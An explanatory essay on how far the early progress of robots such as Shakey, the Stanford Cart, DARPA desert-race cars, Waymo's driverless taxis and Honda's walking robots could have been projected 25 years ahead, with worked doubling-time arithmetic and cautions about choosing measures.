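# How far the progress of early robots can be projected over 25 years

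## What it means to extrapolate from an early robot

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, developed between 1966 and 1972 with funding from the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. It was the first mobile robot to carry out plans that its own software had worked out. Someone who watched it in 1970 and wanted to predict what robots would do in 1995 would have had to extrapolate, which means starting with an early machine's performance, assuming a rate of improvement, and projecting performance about 25 years ahead. People now make the same kind of guess about driverless cars, walking machines and robot hands.

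Opinions of Shakey differed widely at the time. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey*, a retrospective written partly by the robot's builders, that *Life* magazine in 1970 presented it as a machine with a mind of its own, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that artificial intelligence was impossible in principle.

### Shakey and its rooms

Shakey was a rack of electronics on a platform three feet long and two feet wide. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, describes a television camera and an optical range finder on a head that could turn and tilt, and touch sensors around the edge that registered collisions. The pictures were coarse, at most 240 by 240 points in 32 shades of grey. A radio link connected the robot to a large computer elsewhere in the building, which did nearly all the computing. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, trace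 the robot's name to the way the camera shook whenever the robot moved.

STRIPS, the planning program, worked on a list of logical statements recording where the robot was, which doors joined which rooms, and where each box was. It also held a description of each action, which listed the conditions required beforehand and the statements the action made false or true. To drive through a door, for example, the robot had to be next to the door, in one of the two rooms it joined, with nothing in the way. Afterwards the program deleted the statement about the old room and added one about the new room. Given a goal, STRIPS looked for an action that would supply a missing statement, treated that action's unmet conditions as new goals, and continued until it had a sequence that could start from the robot's current situation.

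Another program, PLANEX, executed the plan and checked the result of each step. The 1969 version of Shakey had no such checks, and Raphael (1972), in *Robot Research at Stanford Research Institute*, reported that long plans then had "virtually no chance of being successful". The team designed a harder trial for the rebuilt system of 1971. An experimenter would type an order to block a certain doorway with a certain box. STRIPS would find a five-action plan, and someone would then put an unknown box in the robot's path. PLANEX was supposed to detect the obstacle through the camera routines and send the robot round through another room. Nilsson's collection describes this as the expected course of the experiment, not its outcome.

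Shakey was slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, wrote that even on a very good day the robot took hours to form and execute a plan. The MIT roboticist Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, called Shakey and its contemporaries "excruciatingly slow" and attributed much of the delay to perceiving and modelling the room. Planning took relatively little of the time. Kuipers and colleagues doubt that Shakey covered even one kilometre in its working life.

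Shakey also operated in rooms that its builders had prepared for it. Its vision software found objects by differences in brightness, so the team removed everything else that could cause such differences. Regular overhead lighting and pale walls nearly eliminated shadows, and the floor tiles had no visible pattern. A dark strip along the bottom of each wall showed the camera where the floor ended, and the robot used these edges to correct its estimate of its position. The boxes and wedges had flat faces in plain red, grey or white. The team had first tried black for contrast, but the range finder needed reflected light, and red was dark enough for the camera while still returning a signal. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, also from 1991, Brooks concluded that Shakey worked only because of this preparation. This matters to a forecaster because the robot's performance depended partly on the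 rooms.

### Demonstration, reliability and deployment

"Robots can do this now" has at least three meanings. A demonstration is a task a robot has done at least once, usually under conditions its builders chose. Reliability is how often, or for how long, a robot works without failure or human help. Deployment is routine use by customers outside the laboratory. Shakey was a demonstration, and the Computer History Museum's *Shakey* exhibit describes it as "not a practical tool".

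Finding a way around a building shows how far apart these can run. Shakey demonstrated it in prepared rooms by the early 1970s. In the mid-1990s, according to Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, experimental robots in several laboratories were mapping ordinary offices and choosing their own routes, and the best of them ran for days before they became confused. That was good progress and still not enough to sell. In Moravec's experience customers routinely rejected a transport or security robot that got lost or stuck after a faultless month; they wanted about six months. (He had just co-founded a company to sell self-navigating carts, so this is a vendor's rule of thumb and not a survey.)

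Driverless vehicles were in commercial use before Shakey existed. One was pulling loads around a South Carolina grocery warehouse in 1954, and by 2003 Moravec counted about 100,000 self-guided vehicles in industry. They followed buried wires, magnets, reflectors or other prearranged routes. Companies that sold more freely navigating robots in the 1980s each sold only a few dozen per decade. An observer who judged progress by sales would have seen a healthy industry but learned little about whether robots could cope with places or objects they had not been trained on.

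### The arithmetic of a 25-year window

Suppose a measure of performance doubles every *d* years. The number *d* is its doubling time. In 25 years the measure doubles 25/*d* times, so its growth factor, the later value divided by the earlier one, is:

growth factor = 2^(25/*d*)

The table applies this to a robot that fails one task in ten at the start. The measure is the number of tasks per failure.

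| Doubling time (years) | Growth factor over 25 years | Failures at the end | Success rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 5,800 | 1 in 58,000 | 99.998% |
| 2.5 | 1,024 | 1 in 10,240 | 99.99% |
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 320 | 99.7% |
| 10 | about 5.7 | 1 in 57 | 98.2% |

Because the doubling time *d* is in the exponent, a small error in it produces a large error in the projection. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of two years when the true value is two and a half will overshoot by a factor of more than five after 25 years.

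Worse, a single early robot gives no value of *d* at all, because a rate needs at least two machines compared on the same measure. Kuipers and colleagues report that by November 2014 three robots at Carnegie Mellon University had together driven 1,000 kilometres through the university's buildings on their own. Shakey drove less than one kilometre, so the distance grew by a factor of at least 1,000, or about ten doublings in 42 years, roughly one every four years. But the later total combines three machines, and total distance rises with hours of running whether or not the robots improve. The two figures also can't show whether progress was steady in between, since some exponential curve passes through any two positive values.

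The choice of measure matters as much as the rate. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can't be projected by repeated doubling. Improvement is also harder to see near that limit. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point, but it cuts failures to a tenth, just as a rise from 90% to 99% does. Failures per task can keep halving and distance per intervention can keep doubling, so these measures often suit extrapolation. An intervention is a moment when a person takes over from the robot or corrects it. However, an operator can improve these measures by choosing easier routes or by counting fewer events as interventions.

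Completion rates on long tasks can also hide steady progress. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step fails independently, and the robot cannot recover from a failure, which was roughly Shakey's situation in 1969. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the robot completes the whole task about 1% of the time. The completion rate rises to 12% when each step succeeds 90% of the time, 82% at 99%, and 98% at 99.9%. An observer who recorded only completed tasks would see almost none for years and then a sudden increase, even though the individual steps had been improving all along.

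### Moravec's paradox, remote operation and simulation

Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are harder for machines than formal reasoning, which people find hard. It is named after Hans Moravec, who worked on another early vehicle, the Stanford Cart, and later made dated forecasts of robot intelligence. He attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years to find food and escape danger, so human brains have very refined machinery for seeing and moving. Arithmetic is a recent and awkward use of the same brain, and a computer can easily outperform it. Computers in the 1950s did the calculations of thousands of clerks, but in the 1960s, when connected to a camera and a mechanical arm, they took hours to find and move a few white blocks, and did it unreliably.

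SRI's own plans are a small example of the paradox. Some of the best-placed people in the world judged the hardware well but underestimated the difficulty of vision. In the 1966 ground rules, which Nilsson reprints, they correctly guessed that small, powerful computers would arrive sooner or later without SRI's help. They also guessed that existing methods of visual recognition would be adequate for the project, but Kuipers and colleagues report that very little usable vision technology existed and the team had to develop its own.

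In remote operation, a person controls a robot from a distance. In remote assistance, a weaker form, the person only advises the robot. Raphael noted in 1972 that the remotely controlled devices then in industry had considerable strength and dexterity but virtually no perception or problem-solving ability of their own. Shakey's software had a simple form of remote assistance, in which PLANEX could ask a human at a teletype for help when a plan broke down. A film of a robot at work may look the same whether software or a hidden person is in control, and a forecaster who mistakes the person's control for the software's will set the starting value too high.

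In simulation training, software learns a skill by trial and error in a simulated world before anyone runs it on a real robot. Many simulated robots can practise at once, and falls damage no hardware, so the number of attempts is no longer limited by how long a physical machine keeps working. The method is weak where the simulated world differs from the real one. Fikes and Nilsson describe an early form of this problem, in which the room after one of Shakey's actions often differed from what STRIPS had predicted. A new training method like this can shorten a doubling time partway through a 25-year window, and there may be no sign of the change in the earlier data.

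### Five questions for an early robot

Five questions make one case comparable with another:

1. What did the first machine do?
2. On what measure can later machines be compared with it?
3. What existed about 25 years later?
4. What would a straight extension of early progress have predicted?
5. What was still missing?

Shakey's performance is hard to project because there is no failure rate to extend. Brooks complained that robotics, computer vision and artificial intelligence advanced by building demonstration systems, with no control experiments and very little quantitative data. The best available comparison is whether a later robot could do what Shakey did in rooms that nobody had prepared. Brooks said in 1991 that no mobile robot had yet matched all aspects of Shakey's performance in a more general environment, such as an office. He was promoting a rival approach and had reason to make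 Shakey's line of work look stalled. But Edward Feigenbaum, an admirer, gives much the same picture in the retrospective. He considers Shakey a decade or two ahead of its time, and remembers a large humanoid that a Japanese company showed him in 1993, which walked reliably and climbed stairs but could not plan or pursue a goal. Robots' abilities had advanced separately, and although the office-mapping robots could navigate unprepared rooms by the middle of the decade, navigation was only one of the abilities Shakey had combined.

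Raphael made a straight extension in 1972. He expected SRI to begin "very soon" to work on surroundings that changed without the robot's knowledge and contained moving objects, and to study several robots working together. According to Brooks, neither Shakey nor similar robots of its era ever went on to operate in a changing world. Some of the robots that did so in the 1980s had a different design. Brooks's robot Allen, for example, avoided moving people by linking its sonar readings closely to its motors, with no central model of the room. Someone who forecast in 1970 that robots would one day avoid moving people would have been right, but could still have been wrong about the kind of program those robots would use.

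In the mid-1990s, robots still could not run for long periods without trouble, and they still lacked useful hands. SRI had left an arm off its robot to keep the machine simple. In 2003, Moravec still listed taking out the garbage and assembling kit furniture as jobs that computers would not do for people.

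## Self-driving vehicles from the Stanford Cart to driverless taxis

Driving is easier to measure than most robot tasks because an observer can count the miles, time the run and record each time a person has to take over. Its history also offers two periods of about 25 years over which to measure progress. The first runs from 1979, when the Stanford Cart crossed a cluttered room, to 2005, when a Stanford car called Stanley won a desert race. The second runs from 1995, when cars steered themselves for long distances on motorways, to the driverless taxis of the 2020s.

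### The Stanford Cart

The Cart, which was older than Shakey, was a platform the size of a card table on four small bicycle wheels. *Stanford Cart* (Earnest, 2012) traces it to 1960, when the engineering student James Adams began to study whether a person on Earth could drive a vehicle on the Moon by television. Adams found that the signal delay of about two and a half seconds made the operator lose control above 0.2 miles per hour (mph). Later in the decade Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory took over the Cart as a robot road vehicle. At first, students drove it around the neighbourhood from a desk while watching its television picture. By 1971 Rodney Schmidt had written software that let the Cart follow a high-contrast white line at about 0.8 mph under controlled lighting.

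The next step was to cross cluttered spaces with no line to follow and no sensor except the camera. Moravec, in *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover*, describes how his program did this by stereo vision, which finds distances by comparing pictures from different positions. When a camera moves sideways, a nearby object shifts a long way across the picture and a distant one hardly shifts at all:

distance = focal length × camera movement / shift in the picture

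At each stop the Cart slid its camera along a 52-centimetre track and took nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart. One routine picked out about 30 small patches in the middle picture where the brightness changed sharply in more than one direction, such as the corner of a chair. Blank walls and straight edges were useless because one part looks like the next. A second routine searched for each patch in the other eight pictures. It sometimes found the wrong patch, so the program calculated a distance from each of the 36 possible pairs of pictures and added up the results. Two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough to identify the right distance, because correct matches agreed with each other while the errors were scattered.

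The program then treated each feature that stood above the floor as a circle to avoid, and looked for the shortest route between the circles, like a string pulled tight. It drove the Cart about three-quarters of a metre along that route and stopped. The motors gave no reading of how far the Cart had gone, and the program could predict a move only to within about 20%. The program therefore took nine new pictures, looked for the old features in them, and worked out the Cart's movement from how those features had shifted.

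Each of these cycles took 10 to 15 minutes, so the Cart covered 3 to 5 metres an hour and needed about five hours for a 20-metre course. Moravec filmed three long runs. In the first, indoors, the Cart found its way round a chair and two large cardboard shapes before it met a cluttered wall. Moravec had to stop the second in front of a narrow gap because the battery was running down. In the third, outdoors, the program lost track of the Cart's position and ran it into a cardboard icosahedron, which Moravec moved out of the way. He also recorded two false starts, in which the program never detected a cardboard tree.

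The Cart's program never missed a chair, but it missed plain white cardboard about half the time, because blank surfaces have few corners. The Cart was also so slow that outdoor shadows moved by as much as half a metre between stops, and the program tracked their sharp edges as if they were fixed objects. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Stanford Cart in 1979* reports an overall rate of one blunder every few tens of metres.

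The Cart's speed in the 1970s would have been a strange trend to extend. It fell from about 1,300 metres an hour in 1971 to about 4 in 1979 because the task had become much harder. Moravec's forecast in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980) was sound but gave no date. He wrote that an automatic car would need methods and computing power that did not yet exist, that the need for low cost would delay it further, and that work like his would eventually make it feasible.

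He also knew that about a third of each cycle went on getting usable pictures into the computer, which had to capture 30 raw images for every good one. Finding and matching features took another third, and maps and planning took the rest. He hoped to run the same cycle at least ten times as fast with better hardware at Carnegie Mellon University.

### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded Shakey under an earlier name, created the contest that Stanley won. Congress had set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) describes a small field whose research vehicles worked on difficult terrain but often moved very slowly. Their builders were already relying on an extrapolation, because they assumed that Moore's law, the regular doubling of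 the number of transistors on a chip, would make the vehicles faster later. DARPA wanted 15 to 20 mph sooner, and offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle covered 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, in under ten hours and with no human help.

No vehicle came close to finishing on 13 March 2004. The best, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, left the road on a mountain bend after 7.4 miles and got stuck on a bank. A rock the size of a football stopped another at mile 6.0. One flipped over at its first right-angled turn, and several never left the start area.

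DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. DARPA (2006) reported that five of the 23 vehicles finished and at least 21 went further than the best vehicle of the year before. Stanley won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds, averaging 19.1 mph. Sandstorm came second, averaging 18.6 mph.

*Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how the winning car worked. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically manage the whole course, and the Stanford team concluded that the problem was software. The team mounted five laser range finders on the roof of a Volkswagen Touareg, aimed at the ground ahead at slightly different angles. As the car moved, the lasers swept over the terrain and built a map that reached about 22 metres. The software divided the ground into squares and marked a square as blocked if two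 nearby points in it differed in height by more than a set amount, for example 15 centimetres.

That simple rule was too unreliable for driving. When the car pitched on a bump, an error of less than half a degree in its estimated tilt could make flat road look like a step. On test data, the software marked 12.6% of drivable ground as an obstacle, and such mistakes could force the car off the road. Thrun and colleagues saw that the false steps came mostly from pairs of points the lasers had measured some time apart, because the error drifted between measurements. They replaced the fixed rule with a probabilistic one, in which the uncertainty about a height difference grew with the time between the two measurements.

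The new rule contained several unknown numbers, which the team had the software learn from a human driver. A person drove over clear ground, and the software labelled the strip under the car as drivable and a strip on each side as obstacle. It then varied the numbers one at a time and kept the changes that made its map fit the labels better. False obstacles fell from 12.6% of drivable ground to 0.002%, a 6,300-fold reduction in one component's errors that did not require a faster computer.

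The lasers' range of 22 metres was still only enough for about 25 mph, and the team thought it would need 35 mph. It therefore used a camera to look further ahead. The software learned the colours of ground that the lasers had just found to be clear, then searched the camera image for the same colours out to 70 metres. When Stanley moved from tarmac to grass, the software took less than a second to relearn what drivable ground looked like. The team didn't trust colour enough to steer by it, so the car just slowed to 25 mph if the camera found no clear corridor within 40 metres. The team estimated that without the camera Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes and might have lost to Sandstorm.

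DARPA's rules also made the task easier. Two hours before the start, each team received 2,935 satellite coordinates tracing the route, along with the corridor's width and the speed limits, so the cars did not have to plan a route. When a faster robot caught a slower one, officials stopped the slower one and the faster one drove round it as a stationary obstacle. The cars still had to find the road. In the narrowest pass, the coordinates matched the ground so poorly that a car relying on them alone would probably have failed.

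### How predictable was the growth in speed?

The Cart averaged about 4 metres an hour and Stanley about 30,700, a roughly 7,700-fold increase in 26 years. That is about 13 doublings, or one every two years. The doubling time barely changes if the Cart's speed is taken as 3 or 5 metres an hour.

A bold observer in 1979 could have predicted this almost exactly by assuming that computing power would double every two years and that the Cart's speed would rise at the same rate, since the Cart spent nearly all its time computing. The forecast for 2005 would have been 20 mph. The assumption about computing power was reasonable, as Moravec's machine had about a thousandth of the power of a 2002 personal computer.

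That agreement owed a good deal to luck. DARPA's speed limits or the need to corner safely, rather than computing, held Stanley back for 68% of the course. Speed on a desert track also has a natural limit, and another 13 doublings would far exceed it, taking Stanley's successors to more than 150,000 mph by 2031.

The forecast would also have been wrong about how the later car worked. In 1980, Moravec thought cameras probably had more potential than range finders for advanced vision. Stanley steered using laser range finders and satellite positioning. Its builders tried a stereo camera but left it off because it added little to the lasers.

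Distance between failures is closer to what a customer cares about, but it is a much less stable basis for projection. If the Cart blundered every 30 metres or so, Sandstorm's 7.4 miles in 2004 was about a 400-fold increase in 25 years, a doubling every 2.9 years. In its last 418 miles of testing before the 2005 qualifying event, Stanley had no failure that required its safety driver to step in. That was at least a 22,000-fold increase in 26 years, a doubling every 1.8 years or less. These are loose comparisons between a best run and a test series on different ground. Even so, moving the end of the window by little more than a year changes the growth factor more than fifty-fold.

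Thrun and colleagues tracked the average distance Stanley drove between failures that forced a human driver to intervene. It rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, doubling roughly every seven weeks. At that rate, it would have passed 3,000 miles by July 2006 and approached 100 million by July 2008. Sandstorm improved just as abruptly. *Sandstorm robot makes unprecedented 200-mile autonomous run* (2005) reported that in July 2005 it drove 131 laps of a racetrack in seven hours without human guidance, 16 months after it had got stuck on the bank in the Mojave. Gains like these come from finding and removing the faults of one machine in one kind of setting, and they stop when the setting changes. Thrun and colleagues acknowledged that Stanley could not drive in traffic or tell tall grass from rocks.

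### Motorway driving in 1995

Other cars had driven themselves in traffic ten years before Stanley. Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer in Munich, had been working since the 1980s on cars that steered by camera. In October 1994, according to *Autonomous Ground Vehicles; external sites*, a page on Dickmanns's own website, Dyna-Vision, his group's car carried a guest at up to 130 km/h in ordinary three-lane traffic on a motorway near Paris.

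A much longer test followed in November 1995, from Munich to Odense in Denmark. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* records that the car, VaMP, controlled its own steering and speed for more than 1,600 kilometres. Its software looked for edges in black-and-white images. VaMP usually drove at 80 to 130 km/h, reached 180 on an empty stretch, and made more than 400 lane changes by itself. The group had recently changed processors, which gave it about ten times as much computing power per chip.

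VaMP reached 80 km/h, 20,000 times the Cart's speed, only 16 years after the Cart's runs. That implies a doubling time of about 13 months, compared with two years in the first window. Stanley, a decade later, was slower. VaMP drove on a motorway with lane markings, a smooth surface and traffic moving in one direction, none of which Stanley had in the desert. The measured rate of progress in speed therefore depends heavily on which road the later car used.

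The American drive of 1995 is better known. Carnegie Mellon had been working on self-driving vehicles for a decade, and Roos's history of the subject mentions a 1989 road test of a neural network called ALVINN in a converted army ambulance. In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem took Navlab 5, a 1990 Pontiac minivan, across the country to San Diego. A member of the team wrote in The Robot Report that the van drove itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%.

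The 98.2% covers steering only. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* explains that a program called RALPH found the road in the camera image and turned the wheel, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake. VaMP drove itself for a smaller share of its journey, about 95%, but it was the more automated car because it did more of the driving.

The percentage also doesn't show how often people took over, because that depends on how long each intervention lasted. People steered the minivan for 52 miles. If they took over for a mile at a time, they did so about once every 55 miles. If they took over for a tenth of a mile at a time, they did so about once every 5.5 miles.

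In a 20th-anniversary interview with Carnegie Mellon University, Pomerleau, a member of its team, recalled predicting in 1995 that fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away, or between 2005 and 2015. He thought at the time of the interview that commercial vehicles were still five or ten years off, and called his original prediction not far wrong. San Francisco had fully driverless taxis by 2022, which was within his second range and seven years after the end of his first. His 1995 forecast was respectable given that it was based on one experimental minivan that could not work its own brakes.

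One reason for the delay was that the carmaker Daimler, as Roos notes, lost interest in Dickmanns's work and cut its funding. The technical reason was that cars were not yet reliable enough among other road users. In 2006 Thrun and colleagues called the motorway systems of the 1990s impressive but said that driving reliably in traffic still needed further research.

In DARPA's next race, in 2007, robot cars drove through a mock town among other vehicles, and Stanford came second to Carnegie Mellon. Thrun and some of his colleagues then moved to Google and started the driverless car project that became Waymo.

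### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo now sells rides in cars with nobody in the driver's seat, which is deployment in the full sense. The company's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission show 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo operated in 15 cities across the country by November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*.

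Its expansion and the industry's have both been uneven. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was the first company to run a regular service in the centre of a major American city. It suspended operations in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and General Motors disbanded it in December 2024.

Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 and began to return to them only at the end of July. Its California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then rose by about a quarter in September as freeway access returned. Hubbard thinks the pause explains much of the dip. VaMP and Navlab 5 had demonstrated steady motorway driving in 1995, but 31 years later the leading company still could not offer it without interruption. A taxi service needs every trip to go well with nobody in the front seat, at speeds where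 a car can't safely stop to wait for advice.

Waymo's growth is also a poor guide to the long run. Rides in September were up 50% from a year earlier. At that rate, they would multiply by about 25,000 in 25 years, to nine billion a week in California, or more than 200 per resident. But September's rides were only 8% above the peak of the previous April, which is growth of about 20% a year. At that rate, rides would multiply by about 100, to roughly one a week per resident. The two projections differ by a factor of 250, though both use growth rates from the same filings.

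Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% further. The rate was 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the commission has published figures in this form. The cars had no passengers for almost half of those miles, but collisions per ride also fell by about 29%.

In Los Angeles County, crashes involving Waymo taxis tripled in 2025. The fleet also grew, and the company's reported crash rate per mile has fallen every year since 2023. About 80% of such crashes in the county in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious one. Waymo and its rivals claim to be safer than human drivers, but the Californian figures can't show whether this is true, because the commission counts any contact, however slight, and human drivers don't report every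 minor collision.

### Remote help and the meaning of "self-driving"

Waymo's cars have no driver on board, but they get human help. Hubbard counted 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter, or about four for every 100 rides. The table lists that rate beside the older figures for human intervention.

| Vehicle and period | People in the car | What the figure counts | Result |
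|---|---|---|---|
| Navlab 5, July 1995 | Two researchers, who worked the pedals | Miles that a person steered | 52 of 2,849 |
| Stanley, December 2004 | Safety driver | Failures that made the driver intervene | About 1 per mile |
| Stanley, July 2005 | Safety driver | Failures that made the driver intervene | About 1 per 20 miles |
| Stanley, final tests of 2005 | Safety driver | Failures that made the driver intervene | None in 418 miles |
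| Waymo in California, third quarter of 2026 | Passengers or nobody | Remote assistance stops | About 1 per 205 miles |
| Waymo in California, third quarter of 2026 | Passengers or nobody | Collisions of any kind | About 1 per 166,000 miles |

A growth factor calculated across the rows of this table would not mean much, because the interventions and driving conditions differ. Stanley's driver intervened to prevent an accident in a desert with almost no other traffic, whereas a Waymo taxi may stop for remote assistance only because it is unsure of something on a crowded street. The table therefore makes Stanley in 2005 look more independent than a Waymo taxi in 2026, although Stanley could not have crossed a busy junction. The same objection applies to comparing the motorway drives of 1995 with a modern company's test mileage, where a trained driver takes over on roads that the company has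 chosen.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, argues that the definition of success has also shifted. A "self-driving car", he writes, originally meant a car that could operate without a driver, either on board or remote, and people imagined families owning one. The phrase now refers to a taxi service, which in his view still needs a great deal of human labour. He describes staff in Waymo's control centres, gig workers who earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door left open by a passenger, tow-truck operators who collect cars with worse problems, and depot workers who clean the cars and plug them in. A human taxi driver does most of these jobs.

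His main evidence is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights failed, and stationary Waymo cars blocked many busy junctions. In an explanation that Brooks reprints, Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but may occasionally request a "confirmation check" first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requested checks at once that a backlog built up. Waymo then suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over. It said it had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

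Brooks takes this to mean that a person had to look at the camera images and tell each car what to do, and that Waymo had too few people on duty. He calls the check a debugging feature that should have gone before the cars entered service in large numbers. On Waymo's account, the staff confirm a choice that the car has already been designed to make, and the car goes on doing the driving. If that is right, it is remote assistance and not remote operation, and it doesn't breach the part of Brooks's original definition that rules out a remote driver. He has a stronger case on the other part, because nobody in his account can buy one of these cars for the family. (Brooks has published dated predictions about self-driving since 2018, so a strict definition also suits his record.)

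Whichever description is fairer, the power cut exposed a weakness in averages like those in the table. A distance per intervention measured on ordinary days doesn't show how many cars might need help at once. In the third quarter of 2026 Waymo's Californian cars needed about 1,760 remote assistance stops a day. A company can staff for that if the requests arrive independently, a few at a time, but a power cut makes cars all over a city need help at the same moment.

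Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether driverless taxis make money. Waymo's rate stayed flat at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles across the second and third quarters of 2026, so its cars became no more independent by this measure, although their collision rate fell by about 40%. Two quarters are far too few to establish a trend.

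## Walking and running robots from 1986 to the 2026 sprint record

Honda, the Japanese carmaker, built its first experimental pair of legs in 1986, and 25 years later its humanoid robot ASIMO ran at 9 km/h. In August 2026 a Chinese robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. The history of legged robots therefore includes one complete 25-year window, from 1986 to 2011, and another from 2000 that ends with a sudden improvement. Unlike cars, legged robots can also fall over.

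### Static walking and dynamic balance

Honda's first robot legs, E0, walked statically. Honda's *History of Robotics Development* defines static walking as walking in which the robot's centre of gravity always stays over the sole of the foot. A slow robot that walks this way can pause at any moment without falling, but it has to shift its whole weight over one foot before lifting the other. In dynamic walking, the centre of gravity can leave the sole for part of each step. When it does, the robot starts to tip over and has to put its other foot in the right place before it tips too far.

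Other Japanese researchers had already approached this in stages. Raibert, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, describe a two-legged machine by Kato's group that at first took several seconds over each static step. A later version leaned slowly forward until it toppled on to its other foot, which stood ready in a position that the team had calculated beforehand. Miura and Shimoyama's Biper 3, which walked as if on stilts, was the first walking machine to adjust its steps to the way it was actually falling. That was in 1984. (A 2014 journal article, *Autonomous Walking Humanoid that Astonished the World*, claims that no two-legged robot walked dynamically before Honda's P2 of 1996, but its own table lists a Honda robot that did so by 1991.)

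Balance is hard partly because a foot can push on the ground only within its own outline. Honda's engineers used the zero moment point, where the combined force of gravity and the robot's acceleration meets the ground. Honda explains that a robot is balanced when the ground pushes back at the zero moment point of its planned walk. If the robot's toes land on a stone, the push from the ground moves forward, and the gap between the two points tips the robot backwards.

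By 1993 Honda had developed three controls to deal with this. The robot first adjusted the angle of its foot, for example by pressing its toes down if it was leaning forward. This worked only until the pressure reached the edge of the sole. If the robot was still falling forward, it accelerated its upper body forward harder, which tipped it back upright, much as an accelerating train tips a standing passenger backwards. This left its body ahead of its feet, so it lengthened its next step.

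The joints also had to respond quickly. Yoshino (2000), a Honda engineer, writes in *Development of Humanoid Robot* that friction and vibration slowed corrections in the robots of the early 1990s. Honda reached 3 km/h, which Yoshino calls an average man's walking speed, by giving each joint fast position control that resisted disturbances. It then added corrections from a tilt sensor.

### Raibert's hopping machines

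The American engineer Marc Raibert started with a machine that could not stand still at all. His Leg Laboratory, at Carnegie Mellon from 1981 and at MIT from 1987, built a robot with a single springy leg that had to keep hopping to stay upright. The control program had three separate parts. One set the height of each hop by how hard the leg pushed off. Another kept the body level by turning the hip while the foot was on the ground. The third controlled speed by choosing where to put the foot:

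distance of foot ahead of body = (speed × time on the ground) / 2 + *k* × (speed − desired speed)

The number *k* sets how strongly the robot corrects its speed. If the robot is travelling at 3 metres per second and its foot is down for a tenth of a second, its body moves 30 centimetres while the foot is on the ground. A foot placed 15 centimetres ahead of the body therefore finishes 15 centimetres behind it, and the robot takes off at the speed at which it landed. If the robot is going too fast, the second term puts the foot further forward, which slows the body down.

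Raibert's team could use the one-legged hopper's rules for a two-legged machine because a runner has only one foot on the ground at a time. The program treated the supporting leg as the hopper's only leg and kept the other one short and out of the way. The two-legged machine ran, climbed a short flight of stairs and turned somersaults.

The laboratory's second report, also called *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, gives a top speed of 2.7 mph for the first hopper in 1982. The two-legged machine reached 11.5 mph in 1986 and, after the team fitted longer legs, 13.1 mph (21 km/h) in 1988, more than twice the speed ASIMO reached in 2011.

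The comparison makes Raibert's machine look better than it was, because an apparatus stopped it from falling sideways and its computer and power supply were not on board. The laboratory also built a two-legged robot that balanced in all directions. That robot managed simple running in 1989 and somersaults in 1992, and on its best day it landed seven somersaults out of ten (Raibert, Playter and colleagues, 1995, *Dynamic Legged Locomotion in Robots and Animals*).

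Between 1982 and 1988 the laboratory's top speed doubled about every 2.6 years. At that rate, legged robots would have passed 7,000 mph by 2012. In 1995 MIT News reported that one of the laboratory's two-legged robots still held the robot land speed record, at 13 mph. In 2012 Payne reported on the website Robohub that Cheetah, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, the company Raibert had founded, had set a new record of 18 mph. The record had risen by 37% in 24 years.

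### Honda's robots from E0 to ASIMO

Honda's speeds look quite different over almost the same period. The table combines the figures in the 2014 article with Honda's own.

| Year | Robot | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | E0 | One step every 5 or 15 seconds |
| 1987–1991 | E1 to E3 | Up to 1.2 km/h |
| 1991–1993 | E4 to E6 | 4.7 km/h |
| 1997 | P3 | 2 km/h |
| 2000 | ASIMO | 1.6 km/h |
| 2005 | ASIMO | 6 km/h, running |
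| 2011 | ASIMO | 9 km/h, running |

Honda's accounts of how quickly E0 walked differ. Its history of the project gives 15 seconds a step, while Honda's *CREATING NEW MOBILITY* gives nearly five seconds, as does the 2014 article. Converting either figure to a speed requires guessing the length of a step. If each step was 30 centimetres, E0 moved at about 0.07 km/h at 15 seconds a step, or 0.22 km/h at five. From 1986 to 2011, speed would then have grown by a factor of about 125 or about 42, doubling every 3.6 or 4.6 years respectively.

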